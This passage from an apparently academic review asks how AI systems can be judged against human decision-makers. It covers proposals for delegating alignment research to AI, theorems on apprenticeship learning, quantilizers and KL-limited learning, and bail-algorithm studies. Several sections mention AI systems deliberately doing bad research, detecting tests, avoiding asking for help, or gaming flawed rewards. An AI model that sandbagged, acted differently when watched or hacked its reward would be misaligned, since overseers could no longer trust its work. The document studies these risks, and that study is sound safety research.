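Barnett's standard compares a system with humans, while MIRI's second meaning compares it with an ideal. Steiner doubts that people have one set of true values. If that doubt is right, the ideal has a further problem, because different ways of extending a person's reflection could lead to different conclusions. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to both standards, since a system can match people's present judgments without acting on them. The problem with the ideal also doesn't show that ordinary judgment is good enough for every job. It may be enough for an adviser on care homes,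 because people have long given such advice and others have seen the results. But nobody has ever held the power of a superintelligence, so there is no human record to match for that job.

### Handing safety research to AI

Some researchers have proposed standards for one job, AI safety research. They hope AI systems will soon do much of this work, including figuring out how to align their more capable successors. If so, humans won't need to solve the whole problem themselves, but they will need to know when a system is good enough to take over.

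In 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment. He meant a system that is capable and aligned enough to help human researchers make more progress on alignment than they would make without it. Any gain in progress meets this standard. The system doesn't have to be a permanent solution, because its purpose is to help find better ones.

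Leike's case depends heavily on the claim that checking research is easier than producing it. If that is true, people can let an imperfect system generate ideas and keep the good ones. The claim is plausible for an experiment that someone can repeat or a proof that a computer can check. It is much less plausible for an argument about how a future system will behave when it is more capable than any yet tested. People might mistake a persuasive error in such an argument for progress, and believe they had met the standard when they had not.

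The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the idea in 2025 and set a higher standard by comparing AI systems with the best human experts instead of the field as it is. A system must do alignment research as well as those experts and, as a separate requirement, do it safely. A system with the ability of a junior researcher might pass Leike's test if it saved everyone else enough time, but it would fail Carlsmith's. Carlsmith considers two ways to fall short. People might be unable to evaluate the research well enough to train a system to do it properly, especially when the work is conceptual and no experiment can settle it. Or the system might be able to do good work but deliberately do bad work because it has aims of its own.

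Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, asks when developers could let AI systems replace them entirely. He requires the systems to be both more capable and more trustworthy than the humans they replace, so extra ability can't make up for a lack of trustworthiness. This standard addresses Yudkowsky's objection better than Barnett's does, because a system that knows what people want but doesn't care would fail the trustworthiness condition.

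Clymer supports the comparison with the premise that humans are not especially aligned with society either. The people who now make the important decisions about AI have careers, rivals and shares in their companies, and the rest of society depends on them even though nobody has checked that their values match everyone else's. Demanding perfect alignment from their replacements would be Demsetz's "grass is always greener" fallacy in reverse, because it treats the present arrangement as faultless.

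But Clymer concedes that AI needs stricter checks than people do. There are good reasons to agree. An employer who hires a researcher knows a lot about people in general, and can rely on colleagues, courts and the researcher's fear of prison to limit the harm. Much less of this knowledge applies to an AI system, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the system can detect that it is being tested. The system may also make mistakes that human researchers would not, a concern behind the UK AI Security Institute's objections to automated research. So although the margin in Clymer's standard is small, a developer would need far more evidence to show that an AI system meets it than to show that a new colleague does.

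The trustworthiness condition is also hard to measure for humans. A developer can put a system in the same tempting situation a thousand times and count how often it cheats, but nobody tests an AI company's staff this way, and few of them would agree to it. Without a human cheating rate, anyone judging whether a system is "more trustworthy than the people it replaces" has to rely on an impression of those people.

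### Good holders of a role

The standard can also come from an AI system's social role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose criticism of preference satisfaction appeared in section 1, argue that a system should follow norms that suit its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. They say the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms.

This makes the tester's job easier in one respect. The widow's admissible models disagreed about whether Ash House was better than Elm House, but an adviser who doesn't know which model to use still knows how to behave. A good adviser tells her about the long drive and the better kitchens, keeps her medical history private, mentions any payment from the homes, and leaves the decision to her. The tester can check each of these without ranking the two homes. But an adviser could follow all the norms and still be no help, so the tester may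 want to look at results as well.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It uses a role-based comparison called the exemplary professional test. Claude should ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from such a person. This professional does careful work even when nobody will check it, admits mistakes, and stays within the limits of the job. The test applies to conduct at work, and its aim is to keep standards from falling as AI takes over work from people.

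Adjusting the comparison for Claude's circumstances matters as much as the comparison itself. Claude often can't confirm who it is talking to or consult a colleague, and many people try to trick it. A human professional who receives a strange request can make a few phone calls before acting on it. If Claude can't check, it may be right to refuse a request that the professional would have accepted after those calls. This is the same point Chen and Xie make, and the constitution addresses it by asking what a professional would do in Claude's position.

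In the constitution, the test is mainly a question for Claude to ask itself while it works, and a model with poor judgment may imagine a poor professional. An outside tester would have to use real professionals instead, for example by giving the same cases to several advisers whom their colleagues particularly respect and comparing what they did with what Claude did. Without some such step, people can each picture the exemplary professional differently, and the standard begins to look like an ideal.

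Roles are also less helpful when a job is new. Advisers, nurses and accountants have codes of conduct, and their professions have argued about hard cases for decades. A system that runs thousands of research projects at once does something no research director has done, and the norms for research directors may not cover it.

### Judgment and conduct

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, distinguish between saying that an action is right and doing the right thing. Someone who never helps anybody can still correctly say that it was good of one person to help another. They argue that the moral Turing test examines only the first ability, even in the version that uses descriptions of actions.

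That last claim seems too strong. If the descriptions are accurate reports of what a machine did, then the judges are assessing its conduct, just as a disciplinary panel assesses a doctor's conduct from written records. The result does depend on who chose the actions and wrote them up. A developer who did both could present a very flattering picture, which is a reason to have someone else keep the records.

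The distinction does divide the proposals. Barnett's standard and the experiment with GPT-4 are about judgment, while Clymer's trustworthiness condition and the exemplary professional test are about conduct. The proposals also differ in how good the comparator is. A region that wanted to test a care-home adviser could combine the two choices in four ways:

| | A typical official | The most respected officials |
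|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Does the program rank homes for invented applicants as well as a typical official does? | Does it do so as well as the officials whom others consult about hard cases? |
| Conduct | Does it tell real applicants about a home's drawbacks as often as a typical official does? | Does it do so as often as the most respected officials, even when it would be quicker not to? |

Passing the test in the top row is weak evidence that a program would pass the one in the bottom row, because it may be able to identify an important drawback and still leave it out. Passing the bottom-row test is somewhat better evidence about the top row, since a program that reliably mentions the important drawbacks must have some way of identifying them. It could still be following a simple rule that happens to work for the applicants in the test.

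"Average" can also mean either a typical individual or the combined opinion of a group. Suppose that each official picks the better of two homes 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three officials will then be right about 90% of the time. A program that is right 85% of the time is more accurate than the typical official but less accurate than the panel. If each applicant now sees one official, the program would improve on current decisions, though the region could do better still by having three officials vote.

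## What can be proved about a learner relative to a human?

A test against care-home officials shows how a program did on the applicants in the test. A proof can also cover other applicants, if its assumptions hold for them. Several theorems limit how much worse than a human a learner can do, without requiring anyone to discover the human's true values. Most of their weaknesses come from the other assumptions they need.

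### Matching the demonstrator

Many people do a job well without being able to say how they weigh its different aims. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of a good driver, who balances speed, distance from the car in front and the safety of pedestrians, but could not put numbers on the balance. They proved that a learner can do nearly as well as the human it observes (the demonstrator) without finding the right numbers.

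The main assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A feature is anything about a situation that the learner can score from 0 to 1, such as how close a care home is to an applicant's family. If φ(s) lists the scores of the k features in situation s and w* lists their weights, the reward is R*(s) = w*·φ(s), the sum of each score times its weight. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner knows the features and how its actions will change the situation, but not the weights.

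Now let μ(π) list the total score that a policy π collects on each feature, on average, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before (γ is a little below 1). The policy's expected total reward is w*·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature totals therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. If the totals of the learner L and the human H are within a distance ε of each other, then for every allowed list of weights w:

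w·μ(H) − w·μ(L) ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(H) − μ(L)‖ ≤ ε

The learner therefore matches the demonstrator to within ε under every allowed weighting, which is the kind of agreement the unanimity rule requires.

The algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest gap. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the demonstrator a lead of more than ε. Mixing the collected policies in the right proportions brings the feature totals within ε of the demonstrator's. The weights the algorithm tries may be very different from the true ones.

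Suppose a region records two features of each care-home placement, speed and closeness to family. The table gives invented averages for an official and four programs. The averages are undiscounted, so every placement counts equally.

| | Closeness to family | Speed of placement |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Matching program | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Family-first program | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Speed-first program | 0.50 | 0.80 |
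| Even mixture of the last two | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The matching program does 0.02 worse than the official if only closeness matters, and 0.01 better if only speed matters. No allowed weighting makes it more than 0.02 worse, so the region can accept the program without deciding how much each feature counts.

The official doesn't have to be good at the job for the guarantee to hold. The allowed weights can even be negative, so the guarantee still holds under the reversed accounts that Armstrong and Mindermann used to show that behaviour cannot reveal values. If a film service picks thrillers exactly as often as the subscriber does, its choices will suit her as well as her own do, whether she loves thrillers or hates them. If she hates them, the service's choices will therefore be as bad as hers.

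### Beating the demonstrator under every weighting

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), set out to remove this ceiling. They assume that designers know the sign of each feature, so that more of it is always better if it matters at all. The weights are then never negative, and they add up to exactly 1. Instead of copying the demonstrator's totals, the learner looks for the policy with the largest gain over the demonstrator in the worst case:

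v* = max over L of min over w of [w·μ(L) − w·μ(H)]

This is a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the weights under which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator's. The game's value, v*, can't be negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then choose the best policy for those weights, which must be at least as good as the demonstrator's. Given enough demonstrations, Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds, with any probability below 1 that the designer chooses, a policy whose value is at least V(H) + v* − ε, where V(H) is the demonstrator's value.

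In the table, the family-first program scores 0.3 higher than the official on closeness but 0.1 lower on speed, and the speed-first program has the same differences with the features swapped. Neither program beats the official under every weighting. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an average of 0.70 on closeness and 0.60 on speed, which is 0.1 better than the official on both. If these are the only programs available, v* is 0.1, and the mixture beats the official by that amount whatever the weights.

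Syed and Schapire's guarantee covers the average over the random choice of policy, but their algorithm picks one policy at the start and then sticks to it. The region would therefore end up with a program that is worse than the official on one of the two features. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true weights.

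The learner can guarantee an improvement on the demonstrator only because it knows the signs of the weights. If a weight could be positive or negative, any difference between the learner and the demonstrator would be a loss under some weighting, so the learner could guarantee at best an exact match. The signs are a modest example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A designer who wrongly assumes that everyone wants a fast placement will get a program that rushes people who wanted time to decide.

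### A missing feature

Both theorems can fail badly if the list of features is incomplete. Suppose it also matters whether the staff speak the applicant's language, but nobody recorded this. The official has always taken care of it and scores 0.9 on it. The matching program ignores it and scores 0.2. The true weights are 0.3 for closeness, 0.2 for speed and 0.5 for language.

| | Recorded features | Language | Total |
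|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Matching program | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Even mixture, if it also scores 0.2 on language | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

The program matches the official almost perfectly on everything it can measure but achieves about half as much. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimates of the two recorded features more accurate. The mixture that beat the official under every weighting of the listed features also does much worse than the official, because that result covered only those features.

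Abbeel and Ng show that if the features leave out only a little of the true reward, the loss stays in proportion to the error. In Syed and Schapire's version, if the best weighted sum of the features misses the true reward by up to ε_R in any situation, the guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100, and an error of 0.05 at each step could reduce the learner's total reward by 10. Leaving out a feature that carries half the weight could cause a much larger error.

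Designers could respond by recording everything they can think of, but that takes more data. Abbeel and Ng prove that 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. This formula gives about 7,000 demonstrations for 2 features and 107,000 for 20 if the learner must come within 5% of the largest possible total with 95% confidence. A learner may need far fewer, since the formula covers the worst case. Syed and Schapire's requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and they think the same analysis would apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

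The features also have to be scaled correctly. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) shows that a learner can match the demonstrator's features closely and still perform far worse if those features are scaled differently in the true reward. A shortfall of 0.02 on closeness to family lowers the reward by at most 0.02 if the weight is at most 1, but by 1 if the true weight on that scale is 50.

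Later work still needs a good list of features. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the guarantee in terms of matching feature averages. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) adapts Abbeel and Ng's method to quantum computers and also takes the features as given.

### Quantilizers

If nobody can list everything that matters, designers can instead limit how far the learner's choices depart from a human's. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution D, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by some imperfect score, keeps the top-scoring actions whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to D. With q = 0.1, it acts as the person would in the best tenth of cases,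 as judged by the score.

Keeping only a fraction q of the probability makes each surviving action 1/q times as likely as before. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human, so the quantilizer's probabilities Q satisfy Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

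expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = (1/q) × the human's expected cost

The cost c appears nowhere in the design of the quantilizer, so the bound holds for harms that nobody thought of.

Suppose an official takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, and a program quantilizes with q = 0.01. The chance of disaster is then at most 100 times higher, or one in 10,000. It reaches that level only if every disastrous action is among the top 1% by score. If the score has nothing to do with disasters, the chance stays at about one in a million, and if disastrous actions score badly, it falls to zero. A program that always took the highest-scoring action would have no such limit, because that action might be disastrous.

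A risk of one in 10,000 may still be far too high. If the region makes 10,000 such decisions a day, officials can expect a disaster every 100 days, but the program could cause one a day. The bound therefore doesn't show that a quantilizer is as good as a person. To guarantee that, its score has to improve enough to offset the extra risk. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's theorem in a form that makes this condition easy to calculate. If true performance is the score minus the hidden cost, and the human's expected hidden cost is k, a quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. It is certain to beat the human's if its expected score is higher by more than (1/q − 1)k. With q = 0.01, the gain has to be more than 99 times the human's expected hidden cost. If a disaster has a hidden cost of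 10,000 points, k is 0.01, and a gain of one point is just enough.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm can guarantee a higher score. But the guarantee depends on the hidden effects being harms. Officials may also do good that no score records, such as phoning an applicant's daughter before making a decision. Suppose 99% of an official's actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 99. The average hidden effect is zero, so the official seems to do no hidden harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 might pick only from the harmful 1% and lose 99 points on every decision. Carey proved that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the human has any guarantee.

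Repeated decisions cause another problem, which MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and an official takes each step one time in 100. The official completes all three about once in a million attempts. A program that quantilizes separately at each step with q = 0.01 could take all three with certainty. Quantilizing over whole plans would apply the factor of 100 only once, but designers would need to know how likely people are to follow each complete plan.

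Choosing D is hard in any case, and Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call it the main problem with quantilizers in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. A random action from D has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to accomplish the task. Human behaviour is a natural choice for tasks people already perform, such as placing applicants in homes, but it is much less useful for a task that people would succeed at less than once in a million attempts.

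Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to keep moving forward, but its score measured only how far it leaned. A program that maximised the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximising programs in all three games. They clearly outperformed plain imitation only in the robot game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem. The theorem assumes that the program samples exactly from the right distribution, but Carey's programs had to learn an approximation from a few hundred to a few thousand recordings.

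### A pessimistic learner with a mentor

We can also compare a learner with a human who is still available to help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent receives rewards as it acts. It assigns probabilities to many world-models, which are possible accounts of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates those probabilities as it learns.

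The pessimistic agent considers its most likely world-models, taking enough of them to cover a fraction β of its total belief. It calculates the expected reward of each plan under each of these models and chooses the plan whose worst result is best. Before acting, it also estimates how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action instead if that estimate is sufficiently higher than the worst-case expected reward of the agent's chosen plan, or if every plan might earn nothing.

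Cohen and Hutter prove three things. The agent's expected future reward eventually stops falling short of the mentor's by any fixed amount, so in the long run it does at least as well. The probability that it asks for help falls to zero. And for a suitable event E that has not yet happened, the probability that the agent never takes the action that first brings E about is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ))

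The agent initially assigns probability w(μ) to the true world-model and c_E w(μ) to a pessimistic model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can lower the pessimistic model's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the pessimistic model stays among those the agent considers, so any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor.

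This can require extreme pessimism. If the agent initially gives the gloomy model a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make many of the early decisions, so that the agent has a much better idea of the true model before it acts alone.

This approach is attractive because designers don't have to describe the catastrophe they fear, and the mentor doesn't have to recognise it in advance. A supervisor who vetoes bad plans might not see where a long, complicated plan leads, but would be very unlikely to carry out such a plan by accident. Here the mentor only has to act, and if the mentor never causes the catastrophe, the agent probably won't either.

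The agent can do more than copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and another with a reward of a half. The agent learns to favour the better action and so gets more reward than the mentor.

But the safety guarantee covers only events without a precedent. If an official has once sent an applicant's medical records to the wrong family, the theorem no longer stops the program from doing the same. The guarantee also discourages unprecedented events that would be harmless or useful. The performance guarantee covers only the reward the agent receives. If officials comfort anxious applicants but the reward doesn't reflect this, the agent can match their reward without comforting anyone, much as the matching program ignored language.

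The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum. The agent would need far too much computing power to build except in very simple cases. The theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to catch up with the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can limit the total loss in completely general environments, because one early mistake may trap the agent forever.

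### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Benjamin Plaut and collaborators address this last difficulty in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). They point out that most learning algorithms with guarantees try every kind of behaviour to see what works, which is reasonable only if every mistake can be repaired. For example, a program that tried every dose of a medication would learn which doses work, but it would kill patients in the process.

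*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for environments where some actions can't be undone and there are infinitely many possible situations. The agent can question a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. The paper proves that both the number of questions and the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with a reference policy, grow more slowly than the number of steps. For illustration, if the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in the first 10,000 steps (1% of steps) and 1,000 times in the first million (0.1%).

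This result is more useful than a guarantee about the infinite future because it describes how loss builds up over a finite run. However, it assumes that similar situations call for similar actions. That assumption would be wrong for two applicants whose files are almost identical except for a single line recording one applicant's severe allergy.

An agent also has to notice when it needs help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. It had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in its training could have revealed the mistake.

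Plaut's team then let agents hand over to a mentor and compared several ways of deciding when. One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent had no strongly preferred action, and the other asked at random moments during play. Some much more elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask. Asking at random moments worked because running to the wall does no harm, so a late request is as good as an early one. It would work poorly for drug doses, where a mistake made before asking could harm someone. Plaut's agenda also lists a 2026 paper with Liaw on guarantees for agents that can't ask for help.

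Plaut concedes that an agent with bad aims might deliberately avoid asking. The theorems apply to agents that follow the algorithm, and they don't show that a system trained another way will behave like those agents.

### Staying close to an imitation

Developers of language models already use a form of human comparison in training. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its score on some reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They hope that a system that stays close to an imitation of humans will not do anything humans would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close does not guarantee this.

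The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Roughly, it is how much evidence an observer could expect to gain, by watching the learner, that the learner was acting rather than the imitation. If the imitation would follow some course of action with probability p, a learner that always follows it has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets a learner always do something the imitation would do once in about 22,000 attempts. Quantilizing with q = 0.01 gives a divergence of at most 4.6 nats.

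If the imitation were perfect, any finite limit on the learner's divergence from it would prevent the learner from doing anything to which the human gave zero probability. But examples can't establish with certainty what the human would never do. Suppose officials never send records to strangers, but the imitation gives this a probability of one in 1,000 because its examples don't rule it out. The divergence of the officials from the imitation is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. A learner that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the officials, because it sometimes does what they never do. The quantilizer's bound has the same weakness if D is a learned imitation, because it then limits the learner's rate of disasters to 1/q times the imitation's rate, not the human's.

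Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about new situations. It assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about the human, giving more weight to those a shorter program can express. One such hypothesis is that officials will behave as usual until the first day with more than 1,000 applicants, and will then do whatever maximises the learner's reward. Records from quieter days can't refute it. If the extra clause adds 20 bits to the program, the imitator must give this hypothesis about a millionth of the weight it gives the hypothesis that officials will always behave as usual. A learner can then wait for the busy day and maximise its reward from then on, with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats.

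The divergence needed to come close to the maximum reward is at most d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ), up to a constant factor for the units. Here d is a small constant, U is the reward, E is the new event, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that describes x. The product vξ is the learner's target score v multiplied by the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything so far. The bound doesn't depend on how well the demonstrators behaved or how long the learner acts. More examples of human behaviour help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

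The theorem matters because a maximum reward is often a sign that something has gone wrong, as with the robot that fell over. Nobody can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it based on how positive another program rated the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time.

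Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations that Mixtral learned from had a teacher who kept responding with silence. If so, the 10-nat agent was within 10 nats of the imitation but more than 10 nats from real people. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, when the agent switched to silence. Once a conversation had gone quiet, the imitation predicted that it would stay quiet. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, even though the average divergence per word was lower.

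The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows that a fairly tight limit on distance from an imitation can still allow behaviour that people would hardly ever choose. But the teacher's silence was not catastrophic. It was also a simple behaviour that happened to earn a good reward, whereas the theorem relies on the search for reward itself being simple to describe.

Cohen and colleagues remedy this by making the imitation pessimistic too. It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 that an official will phone the family, and otherwise the official will write, the imitation phones with probability 0.7 and writes with probability 0.1. It asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the hypotheses it keeps include the true one, the imitation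 never makes an action more likely than the human does. A learner within b nats of this imitation is then also within b nats of the human, and can't do anything the human would never do.

The learner needs less and less help as its hypotheses come to agree, but nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitation for a large model. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the limit could hold back a system capable of doing much better than people. Whether human performance is a good enough target is a separate question.

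The table sets out what each of these results takes for granted.

| Result | The human | The features or reward | The environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the demonstrator's features | Provides enough demonstrations, but need not be skilled | Reward is a weighted sum of known features on the right scale | The learner knows the effects of its actions |
| Maximising the worst-case gain | Provides enough demonstrations, but need not be skilled | As above, and designers know that more of each feature is never worse | The learner knows the effects of its actions |
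| Quantilizing | Has a low expected hidden cost, and designers can sample from the human's likely actions | The score may leave out harms but not large benefits | The learner makes a single choice, or chooses a whole plan at once |
| Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Chooses actions when asked, and never causes the feared event | The agent observes the reward, which stays above a positive minimum | The truth is among the agent's world-models, and time and computing power are unlimited |
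| Asking for help when mistakes are permanent | Answers questions throughout the run | Lessons carry over between similar situations | Some actions may be irreversible, and there may be infinitely many situations |
| Failure of closeness to an ideal imitation | Any demonstrator, however well behaved | Pursuing the reward to its maximum is harmful | Something new and simple to describe happens |
| Closeness to a pessimistic imitation | Is among the hypotheses that the imitation keeps, and helps when asked | The reward may be flawed | Computing power is unlimited |

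## Can performance against human decision-makers be measured?

The theorems in section 4 depend on assumptions that a region buying a care-home program can rarely check. The region can instead test the program against its own officials, but a fair test is hard to run because the records may leave out the results that matter most, and the officials in the test may be unrepresentative or may already be using the program.

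### Outcomes that nobody observes

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial in jail or at home. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake goes on record, but if the judge jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. An algorithm that would have released that person is just as hard to score. Care home placements raise the same problem, since nobody knows how a resident of one home would have fared in another.

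*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with bail judges in New York City. The comparison relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing more people than others.

In an invented example, two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 arrestees, so the two groups should be about equally risky. The lenient judge releases 900 people and the strict judge 800. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by predicted risk and hypothetically jails the riskiest 100. That leaves 800 people free, as many as the strict judge released. What all 800 did is on record because the lenient judge actually released them.

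| | Released | Offended after release |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 108 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 80 |
| Lenient judge, then the algorithm | 800 | 64 |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge, with 28 fewer offences. The algorithm also jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge, but with 44 fewer offences, so it was better at choosing whom to jail.

The last row, though, describes a judge and an algorithm working together. The lenient judge had already jailed 100 people, perhaps because of something in the courtroom that the algorithm could not see. The comparison is fair only if lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting such things. It can also test only the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judges did, not of releasing people they jailed, because nobody can observe how those people would have behaved if released.

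In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Both versions free some people whom judges jailed, so the estimates also depend on an assumption about how those people would have behaved. But each version improves one outcome and leaves the other unchanged, so the comparison doesn't require deciding how much jail time is worth one crime.

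That advantage covers only what the researchers measured. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that judges may have aims the algorithm does not predict, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial inequity. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time. But judges may also have aims that the researchers did not measure. For example, a judge may release a mother because nobody else can look after her children, and a test that counts only crimes and jail places leaves out this benefit.

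A disagreement between a judge and an algorithm can therefore mean that the judge predicts badly or wants something else. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tried to separate these two explanations in New York City. According to Courthouse News, he estimated that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that any such estimate needs some assumption about what judges want. The figure is also a minimum, so it doesn't show how many of the other judges predict well. A court that replaced all its judges with an algorithm might lose some who were better than the algorithm.

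### The human, the program, and the two together

Kleinberg and colleagues asked what would happen if an algorithm made the decisions. In most courts, judges use an algorithm's output only as advice, and they may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. In *Man and machine*, a review of AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) therefore treats a tool's accuracy, its performance against judges and its effect on judges as separate questions.

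*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared decisions made by the human alone, the AI alone, and the human with the AI. It used a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either release an arrestee on a signature or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

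The analysis covered 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

The trial could measure whether the tool changed the number of people who paid bail needlessly, though not the number itself. Suppose 70 of every 100 arrestees would stay out of trouble if released. The true number is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If judges release 52 of these people without the tool and 55 with it, the tool must have spared three people needless bail. The difference would still be three if the unknown number were 65 or 80.

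This reasoning assumes that the tool affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told people their scores and this changed their behavior. The reasoning also assumes that one case does not influence the next, which is why the analysis used only first arrests.

The tool never made decisions by itself in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done alone. In the group without the tool, it would have required bail in 195 cases where the judge released the person, and the records show whether those people caused trouble. There were only 89 cases where the tool would have released someone and the judge required bail. The uncertainty comes from this second kind of case, so the range is narrower when judges and the tool mostly agree.

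Seeing the tool's recommendation made little difference to judges' decisions. They required cash bail in about 25% of cases without it and 26% with it, and their error rate did not change significantly. They agreed with the tool slightly more often when they saw its recommendation, in 76% of cases instead of 70%. Used alone, the tool would have required bail in 36% of cases. It would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the judges did, and its overall error rate for violent crime would have been significantly higher. Llama 3, a now outdated language model, was also harsher than the judges when given the same information.

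The Wisconsin and New York studies asked different questions, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people jailed constant and compared how well the algorithm and the judges chose whom to jail. The Wisconsin tool was stricter than the judges, so some of the extra needless bail it recommended may come from the threshold its designers set rather than from poor predictions. A court considering the tool as it stands needs the Wisconsin comparison, but one that can move the threshold also needs to know how the tool would do if it were only as strict as the judges.

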